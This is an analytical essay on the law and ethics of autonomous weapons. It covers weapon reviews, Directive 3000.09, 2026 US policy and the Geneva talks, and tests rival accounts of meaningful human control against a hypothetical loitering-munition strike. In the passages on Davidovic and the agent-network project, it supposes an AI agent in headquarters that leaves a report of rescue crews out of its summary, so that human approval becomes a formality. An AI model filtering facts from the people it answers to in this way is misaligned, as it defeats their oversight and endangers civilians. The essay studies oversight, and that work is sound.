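Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. The ICRC study treats the duty to provide legal advisers as customary for states, but whether the duty to review weapons is customary remains disputed. The United States reviews its weapons anyway under its own policy, which a defence secretary can change far more easily than states can amend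 a treaty.

### Three occasions for legal advice

Legal advisers may deal with the munitions when the state reviews the weapon, when a headquarters sets the rules for an operation, and when a commander considers a particular attack. A different person usually gives the advice at each stage, perhaps years apart.

| Occasion | What the adviser must know | What should reopen the approval |
|---|---|---|
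| Review of the weapon | Targets, ground, weather and enemy measures in the tests; error rates for each type of civilian vehicle; behaviour without a link or satellite navigation | Retrained software, a new sensor, a new class of target, a new kind of terrain, enemy measures absent from the tests |
| Rules and limits for an operation | How the area differs from the test conditions; expected civilian traffic; the share of flags likely to be right in that traffic; who can stop an attack | A new season, civilians leaving or returning, decoys, heavier jamming, a different purpose |
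| Advice on one attack | When somebody last confirmed the targets; who is in the box now; whether the link works; what the strike is for | Guns leaving, civilians arriving, a missed confirmation, the column already across |

Suppose a munition under weapon review has passed 300 trials on summer farmland with few civilian vehicles that run on tracks. The reviewer can conclude that an armed force could use it lawfully in those conditions. The conclusion covers only those conditions because, according to the ICRC commentary, a state should assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Units need to receive a record of the conditions with the weapon. Otherwise, their legal advisers will know only that it was approved.

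Article 36 doesn't specify how large a software change must be to make a weapon new. In Ukraine, recognition models may change within weeks. Fully reviewing each version would stop the updates, but skipping review of them would make the original review meaningless. A sensible trigger for a new review is whether retraining could have changed the error rate on civilian vehicles, which a short repeat test can check.

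The adviser on the operation has to ask what share of the detector's flags would be correct in the expected traffic. Overall accuracy is not enough, because in the earlier example it rose even as most flags became wrong. The law sets no minimum percentage, but if two flags in three are wrong and nobody checks them before the strike, it would be very hard to argue that the force is directing its attacks at military objectives. The adviser should also ask whether the two-hour limit is based on how quickly traffic can change or only on the munition's battery life.

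A dive lasts nine seconds, too short for an adviser to give an opinion, so useful advice has to reach the operator beforehand as instructions. One such instruction is to recall the munitions if the surveillance crew reports no working guns for ten minutes. At minute forty, if the link is working, the advice is to recall them. If the link is down, the adviser can still advise the commander to launch no more. The staff can also try to warn the rescue service, which may still be possible after they lose control of the munitions. At each stage the adviser only advises, and the commander is responsible for the decision.

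### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the American rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the refined review process still did not forbid autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

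Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic settings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data, and must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Quick reprogramming and testing conflict when an enemy repaints its trucks every month, because every test delays the correction.

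Weapons must complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Although the clause refers to intentions, a munition can apply only limits it can measure, such as the time and the edges of the box. The clause would therefore stop the search at minute 120, not minute forty, unless the commander had made recent confirmation of working guns one of the constraints, which the wording allows. It does not require a weapon to break off merely because its link fails, so a drone that loses its link but finishes an attack within its limits would comply.

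Commander's intent also appears in the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A commander can therefore set a stricter limit than the law does, and a lawful strike that exceeds that limit counts as a failure. But the directive requires only that such failures be kept to an acceptable level consistent with the mission, which rules out treating a weapon that never fires as the safest.

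The river munitions would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles and deployed drones against equipment such as incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

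That list covers most of the ways a recogniser's input data can change, but it refers only to *intended* environments and *expected* countermeasures. Moving the munitions from farmland to a town would reopen the approval, but rescue crews driving into the farmland would not, even though a commander has to respond to them. To deal with such changes, the reviewing officials must confirm before fielding that somebody is monitoring the environment, the data and how units use the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review if there is an urgent military need.

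The directive applies only to weapon systems, so decision support software is mostly outside it, even if people rely on the software's rankings.

### Whether the directive still stands

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive by September 3. No new version appears to have been public by early December, so outsiders still have only the January 2023 text to apply. The department may have issued an update without releasing it.

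The memorandum requires the update to ensure the deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and to follow its general policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions of these terms are especially relevant when conditions change. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. A munition that has lost its link would not be controllable in this sense for the rest of its flight, however accurate it was.

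The rules would become stricter if the Pentagon wrote these definitions into the directive as tests that each weapon must pass, and looser if it treated them as general aims while removing reviews to speed up adoption, which the memorandum also demands. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days.

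### Doctrine for machines that act first

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the text in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

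These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they do not authorise any weapon. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Joint Staff described the AI chapter and new material on reducing civilian harm as the key updates. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, during the 2026 war there, but it's unclear whether lessons from that war influenced the text. Only the 2018 edition is public, so it is hard for allied lawyers or legislators to check what the new one requires of American staffs.

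Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This assurance goes further than the directive. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, unless "AI" excludes systems that follow fixed rules. An official's assurance does not by itself create a rule, and a later official can withdraw it.

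On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting under its Agent Network project. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a network of AI agents that keeps human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". A legal adviser's concern is what information reaches the person making that decision. If one agent omits a report of rescue crews from its summary and another ranks the nearby guns as targets, that person approves a target without seeing the report that should have stopped the strike.

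The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for operational commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. A fixed time is easy to check, and it would rule out the worst cases of approval by reflex. But the operator over the farmland already has nine seconds and still lacks a second view of the crane. When jamming cuts the link, no human can make the decision, so the commander would have to use the waiver or forgo the attack. The group also wants suppliers to report known failure modes and suitable uses before a contract is awarded. That would help the adviser at the weapon review more than the five seconds would help the operator.

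### Ten days to review a counter-drone weapon

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to field counter-drone weapons faster. Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo does not change the rules on operational use.

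*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, any rejection requires a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. A requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

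Delay carries risk because drones have been flying over American bases, and ten days is probably enough to review a net or a simple jammer. The deadline starts only when the information is complete, so a reviewer who needs more test data can still ask for it. But the pressure is mostly against refusing, since anyone who refuses must explain why and expect senior attention. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". That version also routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel.

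Reusing earlier approvals needs more care than the deadline does. If one part of government has cleared a component, a use or a test result, others facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up their own decisions. Services repeat a safety review only if a material change creates a new risk. Suppose a base in empty desert has cleared an automatic gun, and a base beside a commercial airport wants to use it. Both face the same drones, but with different aircraft and people behind them. The second base's legal adviser would have to argue that the surroundings are a material change. The memo allows that argument because its wording on safety reviews covers only the same system, configuration and use. The directive already waives senior review for supervised guns that defend a base, so the short legal review may be one of the few independent checks left.

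### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says the command will build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the command is a response to an acquisition system that has fallen behind the technology.

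The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist in full. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, though the planners wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

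The new command's design raises a legal question that the announcements don't resolve. Under Directive 3000.09, the services and agencies that develop a weapon must test it and arrange its legal review, while combatant commanders must use it only as tested and approved. The new command is to have both "service-like authorities" and a combatant command's status, so it could be responsible for both sets of duties. An officer under pressure to deliver drones quickly might then also decide whether a new use still falls within the existing approval. Separate legal advisers for the two roles would reduce the problem.

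### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier may also try to limit how an armed force uses its software. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude runs on the Pentagon's classified networks and supported operations against Iran, fell out with the department over such limits. According to NDTV, the company's position is that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Pentagon wanted to preserve full capabilities rather than accept the company's guardrails. Anthropic sued the administration in March 2026. C4ISRNET reports that a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company by about 1 October.

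The government makes its main argument in the June memorandum. The White House wants to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without approval. A commander has good reason to want this, because a supplier that could switch off a planning tool during a crossing would endanger the column. Elected officials and the chain of command also answer for the use of force in a way that a company does not.

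Heads of agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less direct, since it concerns the *capability* to prevent use, and a written condition in a contract doesn't give a company that capability. A model trained to refuse certain tasks comes closer to providing it.

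Anthropic's position combines a policy claim about whether a human should always make the final decision with a factual claim about whether the model is reliable enough for a given use. A legal adviser should treat the two separately. A government may overrule a supplier on policy, but the supplier may know more than anyone else about the conditions in which the model works reliably. A court can uphold a company's exclusion without deciding whether the model is reliable enough. If suppliers come to fear that a warning about unsuitable uses will be seen as a restriction, the weapon review will lose some of its best evidence.

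### Britain and China

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so it has a treaty duty to conduct Article 36 reviews. Its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. Like the American standard, this lets the amount of involvement vary with the circumstances. It differs mainly in scope, because involvement over a life cycle can include setting limits before launch and need not mean approving a strike.

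China, also a party, took a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva. It would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes as weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify. The river munitions accept an abort signal while the link works and do not learn in flight, so the ban would not cover them, even though jamming can make them impossible to stop.

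### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most support. Their review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts a two-year mandate. Anews reports that the group is to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

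*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a final human order. The United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate for such negotiations. It has long argued at these talks that the existing law of war already governs such weapons, and in 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Russia has also maintained that existing law is enough. Their argument has some force, since distinction, proportionality and the duty to cancel an attack apply to any weapon. However, those rules do not specify what a commander must arrange in advance when nobody will be able to cancel the attack.

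UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding text was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee.

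The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position include allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present. Under these restrictions, self-propelled guns would be permissible targets, but the farmland would no longer be a permissible place to attack them once the farm and rescue vehicles drove in. If people were already working the fields at launch, the commander could not have sent the munitions there.

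## Rival accounts of human control when no human fires

A munition can attack a vehicle that no person has selected, within an area that a person has set. Whether a human controlled that strike depends partly on the facts and partly on what "control" means. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that humans keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. People who accept this demand disagree about what it requires, but most agree that a human's presence is not enough. A person can be in the loop and do no more than press a button by reflex, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

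The rival accounts differ on one version of the river example. The enemy jams the link at minute ten, the guns leave the box at minute forty, and a munition destroys a rescue crane at minute seventy.

### Control over each attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues from the law of war, which places its duties on people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), commanders and combatants must themselves judge whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. Machines can support them with technical tasks but can't make that judgement. Autonomous weapons make that judgement harder for people, because the person who launches one does not choose the specific target and may not even know what it is.

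In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC said that the law requires control over a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* similarly calls, on moral grounds, for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does.

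The ICRC (2026) would therefore prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. "Sufficiently" is hard to define. The ICRC (2019) earlier called the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable in general, because the user is uncertain about the target, the time and the place. If that uncertainty were enough for a ban, every autonomous weapon would be banned and there would be none left to restrict. Predictability must therefore be a matter of degree, and good test results provide only one kind of predictability. If tests show that one attack in a hundred hits the wrong vehicle, a commander can expect about two wrong strikes in 200 attacks, but he can't tell which vehicles they will hit.

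The ICRC would restrict where and when the weapon operates. Where there are no civilians, a wrong strike mostly wastes a munition, so the commander can predict the consequences that matter without knowing how the recogniser will score each vehicle. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons are already used this way, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time.

Some military writers think such rules go too far. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that overregulating autonomous weapons is counterproductive, because experienced operators who know the law could use them to fight more ethically. That could well be true of a munition that recognises guns better than a tired gunner does, but the operator's experience doesn't help if a crane arrives after the operator has lost the link to the weapon.

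If the fields were empty at launch, the commander had control for as long as he could reasonably expect them to stay empty. A two-hour search was much longer than that, and by minute forty, with the link down, he had no control left.

### Missiles that nobody supervises after launch

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, doubts that the lack of supervision is new. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, he describes a type of missile that armed forces have used since the 1980s. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No human supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Horowitz adds that people generally consider such weapons an improvement on the area bombing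 of the Second World War.

The comparison is a good answer to the view that human control must continue until impact, since armed forces have used weapons that fail that standard for forty years. But the pilot in this case has a particular radar in mind, and the flight is short. At an assumed speed of 1 km a second, a missile fired from 60 km away arrives in a minute, whereas the munitions search for two hours.

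Another reply is that an adaptive system's behavior is harder to foresee than that of a seeker that looks for a radar signal. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which follow clear, repeatable rules, from autonomous ones, which interpret an unstructured world and choose under uncertainty. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook accepts that autonomous weapons can be lawful but calls them a "fundamental departure" from all earlier weapons and recommends meaningful human control as an additional standard.

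Horowitz's own newer example complicates this reply. He describes a loitering munition with an image classifier trained to find, say, Russian tanks. The classifier doesn't adapt in flight and always gives the same answer for the same image, but it can still surprise its user because nobody can list in advance every image it will classify as a tank. So even a munition that learns nothing during its mission is harder to predict than the missile, although a system that also changes its plans or memory would be harder still.

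### The soldier on the spot

Soldiers want a human close to the strike for a different reason. A person there can recognise that an order no longer makes sense. The lieutenant in the river example would have seen the rescue crew and stopped. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, makes a broader case for human judgement in close ground combat. He writes that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean.

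Ramos also gives evidence against his own case. In Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He had good soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

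His experience shows that a human on the spot can still hit the wrong people. It doesn't show that a machine would have done better, and one incident can't show whether humans or machines make more mistakes. The soldiers' argument is stronger on which mistakes a person can avoid, because a person who knows the purpose can refuse even a correctly identified target, such as the abandoned gun with rescuers beside it.

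### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define control without requiring a human at any particular point. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people control their own actions. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the process that produces an action must respond to strong reasons for and against it. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may fail this condition, because they can see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger yet be unable to act on it. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out manipulation, for example.

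Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its operators as one extended process. Their tracking condition requires that process to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would change if the room got colder. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them does not track wolves, even if it gets every test picture right, because it would also call a husky in the snow a wolf.

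On this account, the munitions themselves don't track the commander's reason, even if every strike at minute five hits a working gun that threatens the crossing. They would have attacked the same guns if the guns had been too far away to threaten it. While the link works, the larger system that includes the staff does track that reason, because the staff can see the guns leave and recall the munitions. When the link fails at minute ten, that system loses the part that responded to the commander's purpose, so control in this sense ends half an hour before anything visibly goes wrong.

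The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who could understand what the system does and why others might blame him for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a commander who can't stop a munition at minute seventy may be responsible for launching it without a way to stop it.

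One condition can be met without the other. The strike on the crane may trace to the commander even though it tracked nobody's reasons. Tracing may also fail because the tester knew that nobody had tried the recogniser on cranes and the commander knew that rescue crews might come, but neither understood the whole danger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have the commander check beforehand whether the system will allow him to do what he ought to do, and would have designers build it so that he can check.

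An obvious difficulty is whose reasons count, since the account allows a system to respond to the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. A manufacturer could program a munition not to attack near hospitals, and the munition would be under human control even when this restriction defeated the commander's plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They say that deciding which reasons are relevant is a separate moral question, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Their position is consistent, but it means that tracking keeps a weapon within the commander's intent only if the relevant reasons include his.

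The demand for tracking is less strict than it may seem. An artillery shell responds to no reasons, but it lands soon after the crew fires it, so the crew's own responsiveness covers nearly the whole attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow a reasonable threshold of reliability, so tracking need not be perfect.

### Control spread over a weapon's life

Other writers think the argument about the last seconds is a distraction. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on this person draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Life-cycle models take into account the choices people make in research, testing, use, later evaluation and retirement. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon not to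 fixate on what an operator can do after activation and to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process.

On this view, people had a great deal of control at launch. Engineers chose the training images, testers chose the vehicles, planners drew the box, and the commander approved the search. At minute forty, control consisted only of what these people had arranged in advance. A permission to attack that expired without fresh confirmation of working guns would have counted as control, but the original plan did not include one.

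Spreading control over many people can leave each of them with too little. The engineer can say that the tester passed the recogniser, the tester can say that the planner was responsible for the limits, and the planner can say that the commander approved them. A life-cycle account helps with this problem only if it assigns each stage a particular decision and the information needed to make it. Saying only that humans were involved throughout would be true of almost any weapon, including one that nobody could stop or predict.

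Bode adds that control depends on how these contributions interact, not just on their sum. Armed forces often plan to give people and machines the tasks each does best, as if each kept its strengths in the partnership. In practice this division creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of vigilance in people who monitor machines. Bode therefore describes agency as distributed, meaning that the capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction. Testing the recogniser and training the operator separately would miss part of that capacity.

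### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues think that control is the wrong aim for an autonomous machine. They define meaningful human control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. This requires a communications link that the enemy can attack, and it gives up much of the speed that made the force want autonomy. It also fits poorly with how armed forces assign responsibility, which is through command. Under their alternative, meaningful human command, the commander delegates authority through his intent, and the machine acts freely within certified limits.

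They want designers and soldiers to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences like those that guide the commander. They don't try to predict everything the machine will do, which they think may be impossible. After working through their story of the robot vehicle and the wounded soldier, they revise the table they took from Bunker. The entries for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative change from "yes and no" to "yes", with understanding described as functional confidence and initiative as functionally bounded.

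Hepworth and colleagues wrote the story themselves, so it can explain those verdicts but isn't evidence for them. The vehicle interprets its orders well because the plot requires it to. In their example of how easily soldiers could misjudge a machine, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data, but the soldiers might think it had bonded with him. Soldiers could mistake a similar quirk in a munition for initiative.

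By Hepworth and colleagues' own requirements, the river munitions are not under meaningful human command even at launch. They say that a robot limited to a few actions in very constrained settings lacks the capacity to interpret a commander's intent. The munitions received a target class and a box, and at minute forty they were still carrying out that task although it no longer served the commander's purpose. A more capable munition might be given the purpose of keeping guns from firing on the column, detect that the guns had left, and break off. This would improve on the original plan, and its main attraction is that it would work under jamming. But the munition would have to determine which guns still threatened the column, and nobody has shown that one can do so reliably.

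Delegation could also go further than the commander expects. Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine that divides its mission into parts and delegates them to other machines. Each time a machine divides a mission, it has to translate the commander's intent again, and an early error would pass to every machine below it.

### Approval after an agent has chosen the facts

The accounts so far mostly concern the weapon. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is more worried about software used earlier, in headquarters. Armed forces could use agents built around large language models to combine reports from many sources into one picture, known as data fusion, and to manage a battle. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have gone.

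Four features make these agents attractive, and she argues that the same four displace human judgement.

- *Initiative.* The agent decides when to send another sensor and when to ask a human. Older software asks at points that people fixed beforehand.
- *Interpretation.* If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides what the discrepancy means.
- *Pursuit of goals.* It divides the commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it restates his intent as it works.
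- *Memory.* It judges new reports against what it has stored, so it may treat two situations differently that look identical to an observer.

Her argument then needs a minimum standard for human judgement, and she proposes a modest one. Human judgement must be part of the explanation for the outcome. A force's choice of one target over another depends largely on the data used to identify and assess the candidates. If an agent selected and interpreted those data, the judgement of the officer who approved the strike explains little of the outcome.

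Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells her that somebody resembling the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. She signs the charge. One would explain the charging of an innocent man by what the policeman left out, not by her signature.

Davidovic argues that human judgement in designing and testing an agent is not enough if the agent keeps revising its goals and memory, because the designers' and testers' intent is then too remote from any particular strike. She thinks real-time oversight would not solve this, because no person could follow so many steps and the overseer would need another AI tool. The overseer would then be judging whether that tool worked properly rather than whether to strike.

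The prosecutor comparison also suggests the best reply to Davidovic. A prosecutor can demand the whole file or send her own investigator. Similarly, if an officer can call the surveillance crew directly, his judgement may well explain why a strike did or didn't happen. People have always filtered information for commanders too, though a staff officer can explain why he left something out. Davidovic's argument is therefore strong against approval that rests entirely on an agent's summary, but weaker where the human has an independent source and time to use it.

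Her argument does not apply to the munitions themselves, which contain no language model, and she says that human judgement can reduce the risks of object recognition on one-way weapons. But suppose that an agent in headquarters proposed the box and summarises reports for the officer who renews permission to attack. The munitions are launched because the commander chose to protect the crossing, but they are sent to those fields largely because of the agent's choices. If the agent's summary at minute forty omits the report of rescue crews, the officer renews permission, and the safeguard has become a formality even though a human still operates it.

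### Where the accounts really differ

Some of the disagreement is about words. Hepworth and colleagues reject "control" in the sense of direct supervision, but the ICRC's reading of existing law does not always require direct supervision. A commander who sets narrow limits, provides for changes and answers for the result could satisfy both sides, though the ICRC would call this control and Hepworth and colleagues would call it command. The word "decide" is disputed in a similar way. The ICRC says that a human always makes the decision to attack. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that the choice of word matters less than the fact that a machine has taken over a role that used to rest on human judgement. It holds that this change needs scrutiny whether or not the machine decides as a human does.

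The accounts also differ in substance, and these differences appear if the river plan changes in one of three ways. The verdicts below are inferences from each account.

| Account | A person checks the box every ten minutes | A language-model agent does the checking | No checks, but the munition can interpret the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over each attack | Yes, for ten minutes at a time | No, unless a person judges the facts | No, if its effects are hard to predict |
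| Tracking and tracing | Yes, with some delay | Yes, if it is reliable and somebody understands it | Yes, if it is reliable and somebody understands it |
| Control over the life cycle | Yes | Depends on how people tested and limited the agent | Depends on how people tested and limited the munition |
| Meaningful human command | Yes, though people do the interpreting | Yes, within certified limits | Yes, within certified limits |
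| Davidovic | Yes | No | Probably not, if a language model interprets it |

All five accounts accept the human check. Four find fault with the original plan, and Davidovic's doesn't address it. They disagree about letting a machine interpret the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues would accept behaviour that nobody can fully predict if it stays within limits. That seems reasonable for a vehicle choosing a route. But when a weapon chooses what to destroy, a rescue crew may still fall within those limits, and the ICRC would not accept the uncertainty.

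They also differ about the communications link. The ICRC (2026) wants new rules to require effective supervision, timely intervention and a way to deactivate the weapon, which goes further than requiring control over its effects. A munition designed to keep attacking through jamming would have trouble meeting those requirements, but Hepworth and colleagues regard that ability as a reason to delegate.

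### When nobody foresaw the failure

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The strike on the crane may look like one because the munition can't be blamed, the commander did not intend the strike, and the engineers had never heard of the crossing.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that gaps in responsibility exist in practice, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. Horowitz likewise starts from the premise that a human is responsible for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. Both are right that somebody launched the munitions, but a rule that somebody must answer for a strike doesn't establish that whoever launched them deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge,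 intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding a commander who lacked these criminally responsible would be unfair, and courts might not do it.

Whom the failure traces to depends largely on why nobody foresaw it. If the tester knew that the trials had included no cranes and did not report this, the failure traces to him, or to whoever gave him no way to report it. If the report reached the commander and he ignored it, the failure traces to the commander. He did not need to foresee a crane in particular, since many failures can be foreseen in general even when their details seem unforeseeable. He could foresee that traffic in open farmland would change within two hours, and that nobody would be able to respond if the link failed.

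The case is harder if testers had tried hundreds of cranes without an error, the staff had confirmed working guns and empty fields five minutes earlier, and an unusual combination of smoke and heat still caused a wrong strike. Everyone might have acted reasonably, and then nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody might after an accident with an ordinary shell. The state could still owe the victims an investigation and compensation, because some forms of legal liability require causation but not fault.

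Language-model agents would make these cases harder to tell apart, because investigators who can't reconstruct an agent's choice can't say who should have foreseen it.

Ramos told his commander at once that the decision to fire had been his and that he was responsible, although all his sources had agreed. Someone can accept responsibility for a munition in the same way, and armed forces should probably name that person before launch. Accepting it would be meaningless if that person had no authority to change the plan or withdraw the software. After the first crane, the danger is known, so whoever sends out the same munitions unchanged is to blame for the second.
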